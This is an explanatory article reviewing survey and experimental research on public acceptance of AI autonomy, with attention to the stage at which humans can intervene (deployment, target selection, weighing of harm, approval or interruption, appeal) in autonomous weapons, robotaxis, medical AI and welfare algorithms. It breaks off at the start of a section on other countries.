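# Public acceptance of AI autonomy and the stage at which humans can intervene

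## Decision stages and how acceptance is measured

Public acceptance of AI autonomy is the willingness of ordinary people to approve of, support or submit to decisions that an AI system makes with little or no human involvement. Researchers study it mainly through surveys, and much of their work concerns weapons, self-driving cars, medicine and decisions by public bodies such as welfare agencies. People generally prefer more human involvement to less, as Baumann, Urman and colleagues note in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). The usual phrase for such involvement, "a human in the loop", is vague. It can refer to a person who decides whether anyone uses the system, one who chooses whom it acts on, or one who can stop it halfway through, and these are often different people.

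Suppose an armed drone has software that can find and attack vehicles. A commander decides to launch it over a valley for two hours. It detects four trucks, and a person or the software must choose which one to attack. A farmhouse stands forty metres from that truck, so a person or the software must judge whether the likely harm to the people inside is too great for what the strike would achieve. Then the drone fires or breaks off. A human could make any one of these four decisions and leave the rest to the machine, and an army could truthfully describe each arrangement as a strike with human involvement.

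The law of war already treats several of these decisions as separate duties. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If either judgment turns out to be wrong, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, adds that when a target appears suddenly, attackers don't have time for a long assessment, so they do a quick analysis using criteria they set beforehand. A human can therefore weigh the harm at the time of the strike, or can set the criteria days earlier and not be present when the strike happens.

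### The four stages

Deployment is the decision whether, where and under what limits an AI system may be used. It covers both the commander's launch order and the earlier decision to let the army own such drones. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior defence officials must approve many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Tests must also show that the weapon can finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, which includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person who never sees the target can still supply some of that judgment.

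Selection means picking the target, person or case on which the system or its users will act. Weighing means judging one harm, benefit or claim against another, or setting the rule by which a system does so. The two can overlap. Article 57 requires an attacker who could gain a similar advantage from several targets to choose the one that endangers civilians least, so the weighing determines the selection. The distinction is still useful because a machine could be very good at telling a military truck from a civilian one and have no sensible way to decide how many bystander deaths would be acceptable in destroying the truck.

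Final execution is the step at which a decision takes effect, such as firing, operating, braking or refusing a claim. A human can have one of two powers at this step. Under approval, a human must say yes before the decision takes effect. Under interruption, the system acts without waiting for a human, who can stop or override it while it acts. If the operator of an armed drone has fallen asleep, the drone does not fire under approval but does under interruption. Engineers made this distinction long before the current debate. Endsley and Kiris (1995) separated a mode in which the system decides and acts with the human's agreement from one in which the human can only veto it. The US research organisation MITRE summarises their scheme in work on aviation.

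On appeal, a human reconsiders the decision after it has taken effect and can reverse it. The value of an appeal depends on the harm, as the last row of the table shows.

| Stage | Autonomous weapon | Self-driving car | Medical AI | Welfare agency's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A commander launches the drone over a set area | A regulator licenses the car for certain roads | A hospital adopts the tool for one kind of scan | A minister allows the software for one benefit |
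| Selection | An officer picks the truck to attack | No close counterpart: the car meets whoever is on the road | A doctor picks which patients the tool will assess | A caseworker picks which claims to investigate |
| Weighing | An officer judges civilian harm against military gain | Lawmakers set how the car trades a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's | Doctor and patient weigh side effects against benefits | Officials decide how many honest claimants they will wrongly flag to catch one fraud |
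| Final execution: approval | An operator must confirm before the drone fires | The driver must confirm before the car overtakes | A surgeon must confirm before a robot cuts | A caseworker must sign before a refusal goes out |
| Final execution: interruption | An operator can abort the attack | The driver can brake or take the wheel | A nurse can stop an automatic drug pump | An official can halt a run of payment cuts |
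| Appeal | None for the dead; at most an inquiry | None for a crash; a court can award damages | A second doctor can revise a diagnosis | A claimant can have a human reverse the refusal |

Survey respondents also have a different personal stake in each column. They could be the patient, the claimant, the passenger or the pedestrian. Few expect to be a drone's target, so their answers about weapons mostly reflect what they would let their government do to others.

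### The stage and the degree of automation

The distinction between which stages of a task are automated and how much each is automated comes from research on how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions to help designers decide which to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a description of a system should give the level of automation for each of the four.

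Suppose the drone's cameras gather the pictures and its software labels the trucks, so the first two functions are almost fully automatic. In one design, an officer picks the truck and the missile steers itself to it, so the third function is manual and the fourth is automatic. In another, the software picks the truck and an officer fires, which swaps those two settings. Both designs have roughly the same total amount of automation, but the officer does a different job in each.

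These four functions only partly match the four stages in the table. Final execution corresponds to carrying out the action. Selection and weighing both fall mostly under selecting a decision, though estimating how many people are in the farmhouse is analysis. Deployment matches none of the functions, because someone must settle it before the system does any of this work. Parasuraman and colleagues were writing for designers, who ask how to divide up a system's work, but the public may also want to ask whether the system should exist.

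Public debate mostly uses a simpler scale. In ordinary usage, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a human "in the loop" is directly involved in a process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and no human is involved when humans are "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case for banning autonomous weapons, applied the three labels to robotic weapons and sorted them by "the amount of human involvement in their actions". This scale measures the degree of human involvement but doesn't specify the stage at which it happens.

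The label "in the loop" causes confusion because two authorities can use it for different arrangements. Human Rights Watch defines an in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On the most natural reading, the robot may find the target, but a human must order the strike. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with the US military's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. That category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to the target after launch. The first definition therefore places the human at final execution, while the second places the human at selection. A respondent who tells a pollster that weapons should keep a human in the loop could mean either arrangement or neither.

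The labels for the weapons are no more consistent. Commentary in Just Security, an online journal on national security law, complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. Under the standard US definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from a "human operator". The Pentagon dropped the word "human" in 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text still defines an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered another update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a new definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. If that is right, the selection stage can take place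 in a data centre far from the drone.

The degree of human control matters, and a formal place in the loop can overstate it. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision was so limited. An operator has little control if they have two seconds to veto a strike, or if automation bias leads them to follow the machine despite contrary evidence. Lawyers and diplomats discuss this problem under the name "meaningful human control". Survey respondents who read that "a human approves each strike" have to guess whether this means a careful review or a reflex.

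### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

Acceptance is willingness to approve of, support or submit to a use of AI. Trust here means confidence that the system is reliable. Baumann and colleagues treat the two as distinct, though trust can help to predict acceptance. A patient may believe that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still refuse to let it choose her treatment. The reverse also happens, as when someone accepts a tool he thinks is mediocre because the alternative is a nine-month wait.

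A third attitude is belief in legitimacy, the belief that whoever makes a decision has the right to make it and has made it properly, so that people ought to respect the result even when it goes against them. A man who loses his benefits may think the agency's software is inaccurate but still believe the agency is entitled to use it, at least until an appeal. Another may agree that the software got his case right but think a machine had no right to decide it. Human involvement could plausibly change any of these attitudes without changing the others. For instance, an appeal might make a system seem more legitimate without affecting how reliable its first decisions are. Studies that measure trust or perceived fairness are therefore only indirect evidence about acceptance.

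The wording of the outcome question also matters. Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and about the same number in mid-2023. They asked separately how acceptable people found AI in a given kind of decision and how much human control they wanted. The options for control were human-only decisions, human decisions with AI help, AI decisions with possible human intervention, and full autonomy. Between the two waves, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share wanting human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. The second question measures how much control people ask for when given a list of options. An experiment is needed to test whether having that control would make them accept a system more readily.

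### Vignette and conjoint experiments

In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short story that differ in one or a few details, and randomly assign each participant to read one. One group might read that an operator must approve each drone strike, while another reads that the drone fires without approval. All participants then say how much they support using the drone. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, politics and general enthusiasm for technology, so a clear difference in support comes from the changed detail. But each version needs enough readers of its own, so a researcher who wants to vary five details at once can quickly need more participants than are available.

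Conjoint experiments vary many features together. Participants usually see two profiles side by side, such as two drones, with randomly drawn error rates, costs, expected civilian harm and forms of human control. They choose the one they prefer, then repeat this for several more pairs. To estimate the effect of one feature, the researcher compares how often people chose profiles with it and profiles without it.

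Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people each judge five pairs, which makes 10,000 profiles. Half of the profiles include human approval before firing and half do not. People choose 2,800 of the 5,000 profiles with approval, or 56%, and 2,200 of the 5,000 without it, or 44%. The estimated effect of approval is

56% − 44% = 12 percentage points.

The average marginal component effect is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary according to the study design.

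The 56% is the share of drones with human approval that participants chose, not the share of people who support such drones. Each participant had to pick one drone from every pair, even if they would ban them all, so many researchers also ask for a separate rating of each profile. The 56% also understates how often participants chose approval when only one drone in the pair had it. If chance assigns approval to each drone separately, about half of the pairs contain two drones with approval or two without, and approval cannot affect the choice in those pairs. In the remaining 2,500 pairs of the invented data, participants chose the drone with approval 1,550 times, or 62%. The 12-point difference could come from a mild preference that nearly everyone shares, or from a minority who always insist on approval while the rest ignore it, and the average does not show which.

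### When a study shows an effect of stage

A study can isolate the effect of stage only if it varies when the human can intervene and keeps the task, the accuracy and the amount of human control the same. If the task changes too, people may be reacting to the task. If the scenario doesn't state the accuracy, many participants will assume that a human check means fewer mistakes. They might then like the check only because they expect it to prevent mistakes, and accept more accurate software just as readily. The amount of control is the hardest to keep constant, because moving a human from one stage to another tends to give that person more or less to do.

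A study that passed might use two versions of the drone story. In one, an officer picks one of the four trucks, or none, and the software does everything else. In the other, the software picks the truck and the officer decides whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. Both officers have a minute, the same pictures and the power to prevent the strike, and the rate of mistaken attacks is the same in both versions. A difference in acceptance would then be hard to explain by anything other than the stage at which the officer decides. Some participants might still feel that the officer who picks the truck has more control, so it would help to ask them how much control they think each officer has. Approval and interruption are even harder to compare fairly, because most people would probably think that having to approve an action gives a person more control than being able to stop it.

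Even a large, careful survey can fail to show whether people care about the stage at which humans can intervene. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support for the three lethal uses fell as automation rose, and a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six in every country. This is decent evidence that people dislike the combination of lethal force and full autonomy. It cannot show that they care about the stage, because the three lethal uses involve different work: identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and destroying enemy units. The first two descriptions also don't state the human's role, and every respondent rated all six uses instead of being randomly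 assigned different descriptions.

The same data show how a broad measure can hide a specific objection. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Across the six uses combined, that attitude had almost no association with support (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where zero means none). For the fully autonomous lethal system alone, the coefficient was −0.17, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. A single score for "military AI" would hide this association, and could also hide an effect of the stage at which humans can intervene.

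Comparing separate studies does not solve the problem, because they differ in more than the decision stage. A survey about who selects targets and another about who can override a car also differ in task, country and wording. They usually differ in date as well, which can matter, since the Swiss figures moved by seven or eight points in about a year and a half with the same questionnaire.

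## Human control over whether a system is deployed

The people in charge control deployment by authorising a system or refusing to, and by limiting where it runs, for how long and for what purpose. They can also order tests beforehand and consult the people it will affect. Once it is running, they can let an outside body, such as a parliament or an inspectorate, check how it is working, and they can withdraw it.

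None of these powers lets a human decide a particular case. Suppose the armed drone from the previous section has no radio link after launch. The commander has studied the valley, limited the flight to two hours and restricted the targets to military trucks. Twenty minutes after launch, a family stops beside one of the trucks to help its driver with a flat tyre. A scout tells the commander, but she cannot stop the strike, even though she had full control over whether to deploy the drone.

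A drone operator can still ground her other drones the next morning. This is withdrawal, which differs from interruption because it affects only future flights. Similarly, if a minister scraps a welfare agency's software after a thousand wrong refusals, those refusals stand and each claimant still has to appeal.

Few experiments address whether people would accept a system that decides alone if they knew that humans had authorised it, tested it and could withdraw it. The two most relevant vary both the conditions of deployment and the human's role in individual decisions, which allows a rough comparison.

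### Algorithms in public agencies

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, showed each of 1,213 US adults five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. They randomly varied nine features of the proposals and asked whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient. Some features concerned the programme as a whole, such as the tool's accuracy, whether the government developed it in-house, whether stakeholders took part and what oversight there was. Others concerned how each person was treated: notice, an explanation of the decision, the option of a hearing, and human involvement in the decision.

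Haim and Yogev expected both programme oversight and human involvement in decisions to increase public support. In their summary, they credit the features that give individuals more say or attention: explanations, notice, hearings and human involvement. They do not list oversight mechanisms or stakeholder engagement among the key components of public support. This suggests that participants cared more about human involvement in decisions than about programme oversight, although oversight could still have had a smaller effect. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of when humans intervene, because a hearing adds control by giving the claimant an extra chance to object.

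They also found that the policy domain mattered more for acceptability and fairness than any other feature, including all the safeguards. Deciding which programmes may use an algorithm is a deployment decision, so a government that wants public support may gain more by choosing programmes where people accept algorithms than by adding safeguards elsewhere.

The evidence on public consultation is mixed. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 65% of respondents worried that the public would have too little involvement in creating and maintaining government algorithms. But people can express a worry in a survey without having to give anything up. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint studies in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between alternative algorithms for use in policing and health care. They were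 willing to give up both stakeholder involvement and transparency for small gains in effectiveness. People may sincerely want consultation and still prefer a slightly more effective tool.

A vaguer promise of human oversight can have a large effect. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked 294 US online workers to read 30 short descriptions each of public decisions made by a computer program, and to rate their agreement that "this decision is legitimate" from −100 to +100. The average rating was −26 when the organisation gave no notice and had no oversight, −4 when it told citizens that a program made the decision, and +9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the rating by about 11 points, so hiring the professional, compared with doing nothing, raised legitimacy by about as much as cutting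 the error rate by thirty percentage points.

Waldman and Martin call this arrangement a human in the loop, but participants were not told whether the professional reviewed every case, could overturn a decision or only monitored the program. Some probably imagined a caseworker and others an auditor. The study is good evidence that people want a responsible human involved, but it provides little evidence about the stage at which they want that involvement. It also measures legitimacy rather than acceptance.

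### Officers' trust in military AI

Outside oversight did better in the military experiment. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 100 officers gave high-quality responses. Each rated nine scenarios, for a total of more than 800 ratings. Lushenko did not aim for a representative sample of the US military.

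Each scenario described a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- precision
- the degree of autonomy
- civilian deaths
- soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation (none, US or international)
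- which other country had adopted the technology

Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1.

Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems in which a human kept some control. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always bring more trust. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

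International oversight of the technology therefore mattered about as much as the choice between shared control and full autonomy. Both effects were modest, at a little over a third of a point on the original five-point scale. The consequences of using the system mattered far more. On the rescaled measure, trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of civilian deaths than at the lowest.

Lushenko also reports that officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology more, by 0.14. This is weaker evidence, because congressional approval was not one of the nine attributes he randomised. The estimate compares officers with different opinions, and it is statistically significant only by a lenient test.

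These results concern officers' trust, not public acceptance. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Officers also have their own reasons to favor outside rules. Lushenko suggests that international oversight could spread the responsibility for civilian casualties, and that approval by Congress could shield commanders from blame. These benefits would matter little to civilians. He also cites Kreps and colleagues (2023), who found that differences in regulation did not change public support for AI. The officers' reactions to regulation are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary citizens would react.

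### Permission, licensing and prior testing

Robotaxi polls measure opinion on deployment very directly, since nobody drives the car once a regulator has allowed it onto the road. YouGov polled Londoners for the city's government, the GLA, which published the results in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). At the time, several companies were still seeking approval to carry passengers in London (London Assembly, 2026). City & State New York's *Poll* (2026) reports a market research project's survey of 500 New Yorkers. The Illinois figure, in Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026), comes from groups with a stake in the issue, including a union that represents drivers. The San Francisco figures come from *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group.

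| Place and date | What people judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2026 | Use of robotaxis in the city | 29% | 42% |
| New York City, January 2026 | Whether robotaxis should be legal | 34% | 45% |
| Illinois, February 2026 | Allowing any driverless vehicles on the road | not comparable | almost two-thirds |
| San Francisco, September 2023 | Allowing driverless passenger service | 44% | 51% |
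| San Francisco, July 2025 | Allowing driverless passenger service | 67% | 29% |

In San Francisco, support rose by 23 points in under two years on a question that specified fully autonomous, driverless vehicles. Many people came to accept the cars while they still had no human driver. *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, in Mass Transit, reports similar evidence of acceptance from a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, in which 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively.

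Familiarity is a plausible explanation. In national surveys, people are more likely to favour legal robotaxis if they live where Waymo already operates, according to City & State New York. Companies may have started in friendlier cities, which would produce the same pattern, but that can't explain a rise in support within one city. If familiarity is the cause, a regulator who waits for public acceptance before permitting robotaxis may wait a long time, because people would have little chance to become familiar with them.

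These polls don't show how much testing before deployment would increase acceptance. When the GLA let Londoners pick up to three main concerns, 28% chose the technology being new and not yet fully tested, and the same share chose the absence of a human driver. Testing might ease the first concern but not the second.

Support for testing AI systems in general before use is very high. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 US adults who read arguments on both sides before answering. It covered AI that makes decisions with a large effect on people's lives, for instance in welfare, hiring and health care. Seventy-nine percent supported a government test before use, and 78% supported government audits of systems already in use, with companies required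 to fix any problems found. Support for testing was this high even though most respondents also found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation.

More recent polls cover the most powerful AI systems. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of US adults supported independent review before deployment and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. The poll that comes closest to asking about a licence is an undated one in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, where 73% favoured safety requirements combined with approval from a government board before deployment. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. The exact percentages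 should be treated with some caution, because support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

People agree less about who should hold these powers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at six or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, partnerships between countries or between government and business were popular.

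In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals randomly varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People preferred international rules more clearly for warfare than for the other two uses, although US respondents showed no clear preference between national and international rules across the three uses.

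All these surveys show that people want control at deployment. But a respondent can demand a government test for a hiring algorithm and still refuse to let it judge her application after it passes. To find out whether the test makes people more accepting, researchers would need to describe the same system, with the same error rate, to two groups and tell only one that the government had tested it. The question is practical because some countries and states already have laws on market access and audits, which a later section covers.

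### Whether control at deployment is enough

The argument for relying on deployment control is that humans make the important decisions before the system is deployed. If they set the targets, the area and the acceptable harm, a system that stays within those limits is carrying out their judgment. Lushenko likewise describes "human off the loop" weapons as operating without human oversight but, at least ostensibly, according to commanders' priorities, rules of engagement and humanitarian law.

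The people who set the limits may also be able to judge better than an operator can. They can take weeks, consult lawyers and engineers, and study how the system handled thousands of test cases. An operator may have only ten seconds to decide and be prone to automation bias. On this view, asking the operator to approve each strike causes delay and gives people someone to blame, but does little to improve the decision.

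In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that legislators cannot depend on human overseers to make a government algorithm safe. He proposes that before deploying an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in a written report, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win approval through a public review. Agency leaders would then answer for the harm, instead of the caseworkers overseeing the software. Green also rejects simply removing human oversight and letting algorithms run autonomously. His proposal supports stronger control over deployment but doesn't show that this control is sufficient.

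Critics reply that if humans decide only whether to deploy a system, nobody judges the individual case. Suppose a minister approves software that handles 200,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 2,000. The minister has judged the error rate, and may be right that caseworkers would do worse. But he has never considered the woman whose wages the software counts twice because her two part-time employers have the same name. The software has no rule for her case because nobody anticipated it.

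In public administration, this objection is partly about authority. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that automation undermines the expertise that justifies giving agencies so much power. If officials no longer apply that expertise to individual claims, it's less clear why the agency should have discretion over them. The problem remains even if the software makes few errors, because no official has considered the circumstances of the claimants it treats correctly.

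Defenders of deployment control can respond by calling for tighter limits. A commander who fires a missile at one radar station in an empty desert, to arrive within two minutes, comes close to judging the individual case even if she can't recall the missile. She does not come close when she sends a drone over a town for six hours. Deployment control therefore depends heavily on how well the people who set the limits can foresee what the system will encounter. Many Londoners seem to doubt that anyone can do this for city streets. In the GLA poll, their most common concern about robotaxis, chosen by 48%, was how the vehicle would respond to unexpected situations. They may doubt the car's competence more than they object to the lack of a human decision, and better technology would address only the first concern.

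Haim and Yogev's participants did not treat human control at deployment as enough, since they also wanted hearings and human involvement after the government had adopted the algorithm. If the public thought such control was enough, people would be equally willing to accept two equally accurate systems that a human had authorised under the same limits, whatever happened afterwards. A drone experiment in the next section also tests this, because a human commander decides on deployment in every version.

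## Who selects targets, applicants and patients

After a weapon is deployed, either a person or the weapon itself must still select the target, and the usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on which does. Some existing weapons select their own targets. Israel's Harpy stays in the air until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Its users set the parameters before launch and can no longer override it once it has found a matching target.

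Software can draw up a list of targets, select which job applicants get an interview, and choose which patients a doctor sees first. A human may then make the final decision, as when an officer reviews the list of targets. People might object to any selection by a machine, or only if no human makes the final decision.

### A drone that chooses its own target

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, report an experiment with 999 US adults, recruited online in June 2022 with quotas for gender and party. Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander was deciding which of two drones to send. A human pilot controls the remote-controlled drone and chooses its target, while a computer program controls the autonomous drone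 and, once activated, chooses the target without further human input. Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

The control group read nothing more, and only 7% of its members preferred the autonomous drone. The other four groups also read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, based on data from earlier operations. Two groups read that the risk was equal for both drones, one that it was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone, and one that it was much higher for the remote-controlled drone. One of the two groups told that the risk was equal also read that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians.

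The researchers report the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the control group, 7% preferred the autonomous drone and 93% did not, so the odds were 7/93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The equal-risk group had an odds ratio of 2.01 compared with the control group, so its odds were about 0.075 × 2.01 = 0.151. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share:

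0.151 / 1.151 ≈ 13%.

The same steps give approximate shares for the groups with unequal risks.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 against the control group | about 13% |
| Equal, with accountable officers | no significant difference from equal risk | roughly the same as for equal risk |
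| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.24 against equal risk | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.24 against modestly higher risk | about 66% |

Only the 7% comes directly from the study. The other percentages could be a few points off, because 7% is rounded and the regressions may adjust for characteristics such as age and politics. Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of shares. In the table, the share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose from about 13% to 61%, which is less than fivefold, although the odds ratio is 10.24.

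Each group had about 200 people, so the 7% who chose the autonomous drone in the control group were about 15 people. The rise to 13% represents roughly a dozen more people and is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.034). The jump to 61% is far too large to be due to chance, but the further rise to 66% could easily be.

In this experiment, most people were not satisfied with human control over deployment alone, at least when the human alternative was no less accurate. The commander authorised the strike in every version, and about 87% of the equal-risk group still wanted a pilot to choose the target.

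Many of the people who chose the pilot had only a weak preference for human control. Because respondents were randomly assigned to groups, the shares in each group can be compared. About one person in eight would choose the autonomous drone at equal risk. Roughly half would choose the pilot at equal risk but switch to the autonomous drone if it were modestly safer. About a third would keep the pilot even if the autonomous drone were much safer. When the risks are equal, a forced choice between the two drones hides how strong these preferences are, because someone who cares almost entirely about civilian deaths and very slightly about human control will still choose the pilot.

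The experiment also can't isolate the effect of selection. The pilot picks the target, but he can also judge whether the danger to the villagers is too great and decide not to fire. Replacing him with a program means that no human chooses the target, weighs the danger or fires. To measure the effect of selection alone, researchers would need another version in which the program picks the target and the pilot decides whether to attack it.

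An older survey comparing remotely operated and autonomous weapons found a smaller preference for human control. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, the Open Roboethics Institute reported in 2015 that 71% of respondents would rather their country used remotely operated weapons. When asked which kind they would rather be attacked by, 60% chose remotely operated weapons. People may care less about who picks the target when they imagine being the target, although a single survey is weak evidence for that.

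### Mistakes, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied which objections to autonomous weapons affect public support. They distinguish objections that better technology could remove, such as a high error rate, from objections that would apply even to a perfect machine. In polls, opponents seem to raise the second kind more often. The researchers cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66% of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line and 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and a survey in which 42% of opponents worried about technical failures.

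In the experiment, however, information about mistakes had by far the largest effect. A separate sample of 300 Americans, given the control group's scenario, estimated the risk of hitting the wrong people at an average of around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to prefer it. In the main experiment, most people in the control group who chose the pilot gave reasons to do with mistakes, for instance that a person could better tell civilians from insurgents.

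This evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that worries about accidents are a major reason for the aversion, but those worries cannot fully explain it. If people rejected the autonomous drone only because they expected it to make more mistakes, telling them that the risks were equal should have raised its share from 7% to nearly half. It rose only to about 13%. Some participants may not have believed the figures. The researchers asked them to recall the risk they had read about, but this doesn't show that they believed it. Others may forgive a pilot's mistake more readily than a program's, since psychologists have found that people generally tolerate human errors more than machine errors.

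*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. The experiments varied the balance of human and machine autonomy and examined support for military force, trust in the system, and blame for drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. The level of autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, but interpersonal trust, roughly the kind people place in one another, fell as the machine became more autonomous.

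These results seem to conflict with the estimates of 55% and 37%. This may be because people who compare two drones look for differences between them, while people who read about only one have nothing to compare it with. If so, the comparison partly causes the belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. The decline in interpersonal trust could also help explain why so many people chose the pilot when the risks were equal. They may have thought the program was just as accurate but trusted it less than they would a person.

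Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's unlawful killings, because nobody chose the target. The public partly agrees. In another survey of 1,037 Americans by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Zwald and colleagues similarly found that people blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

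Naming accountable officers did not make the autonomous drone more popular, and participants rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. One reason may be that participants were told officers would answer for an unlawful strike, but not how anyone could prove an officer was at fault when a program had picked the target. Many people may also have assumed that some officer would be accountable anyway. So although the result shows that a sentence about accountable officers does not reassure people, they might still reject a weapon for which nobody was responsible.

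In the same survey, beliefs about legal or moral responsibility did not predict which drone people preferred. People were more likely to prefer the autonomous drone if they thought it was less likely to misidentify targets, more likely to complete the mission, or a more ethical way to kill. The analysis included only about 160 people and tested eight overlapping beliefs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of beliefs about responsibility.

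Of the objections to autonomous weapons, the one about dignity seems the hardest to resolve with better technology. Critics argue that a machine treats its victims as data points because it cannot understand what it means to take a life. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the original participants said whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether an autonomous execution device would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity. People with higher average scores across the three questions were less likely to have preferred the autonomous drone. This result is partly circular, because saying that only humans should kill humans is close to rejecting the autonomous drone.

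Even these people were often willing to compromise, and seemed on balance to set aside their concerns about dignity when the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the autonomous drone and by the piloted one, though 41% thought the autonomous killing would be less ethical. Some participants in the main experiment objected on principle, like the one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", but they didn't frame their objections in terms of the victim's dignity.

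### The same question in other countries

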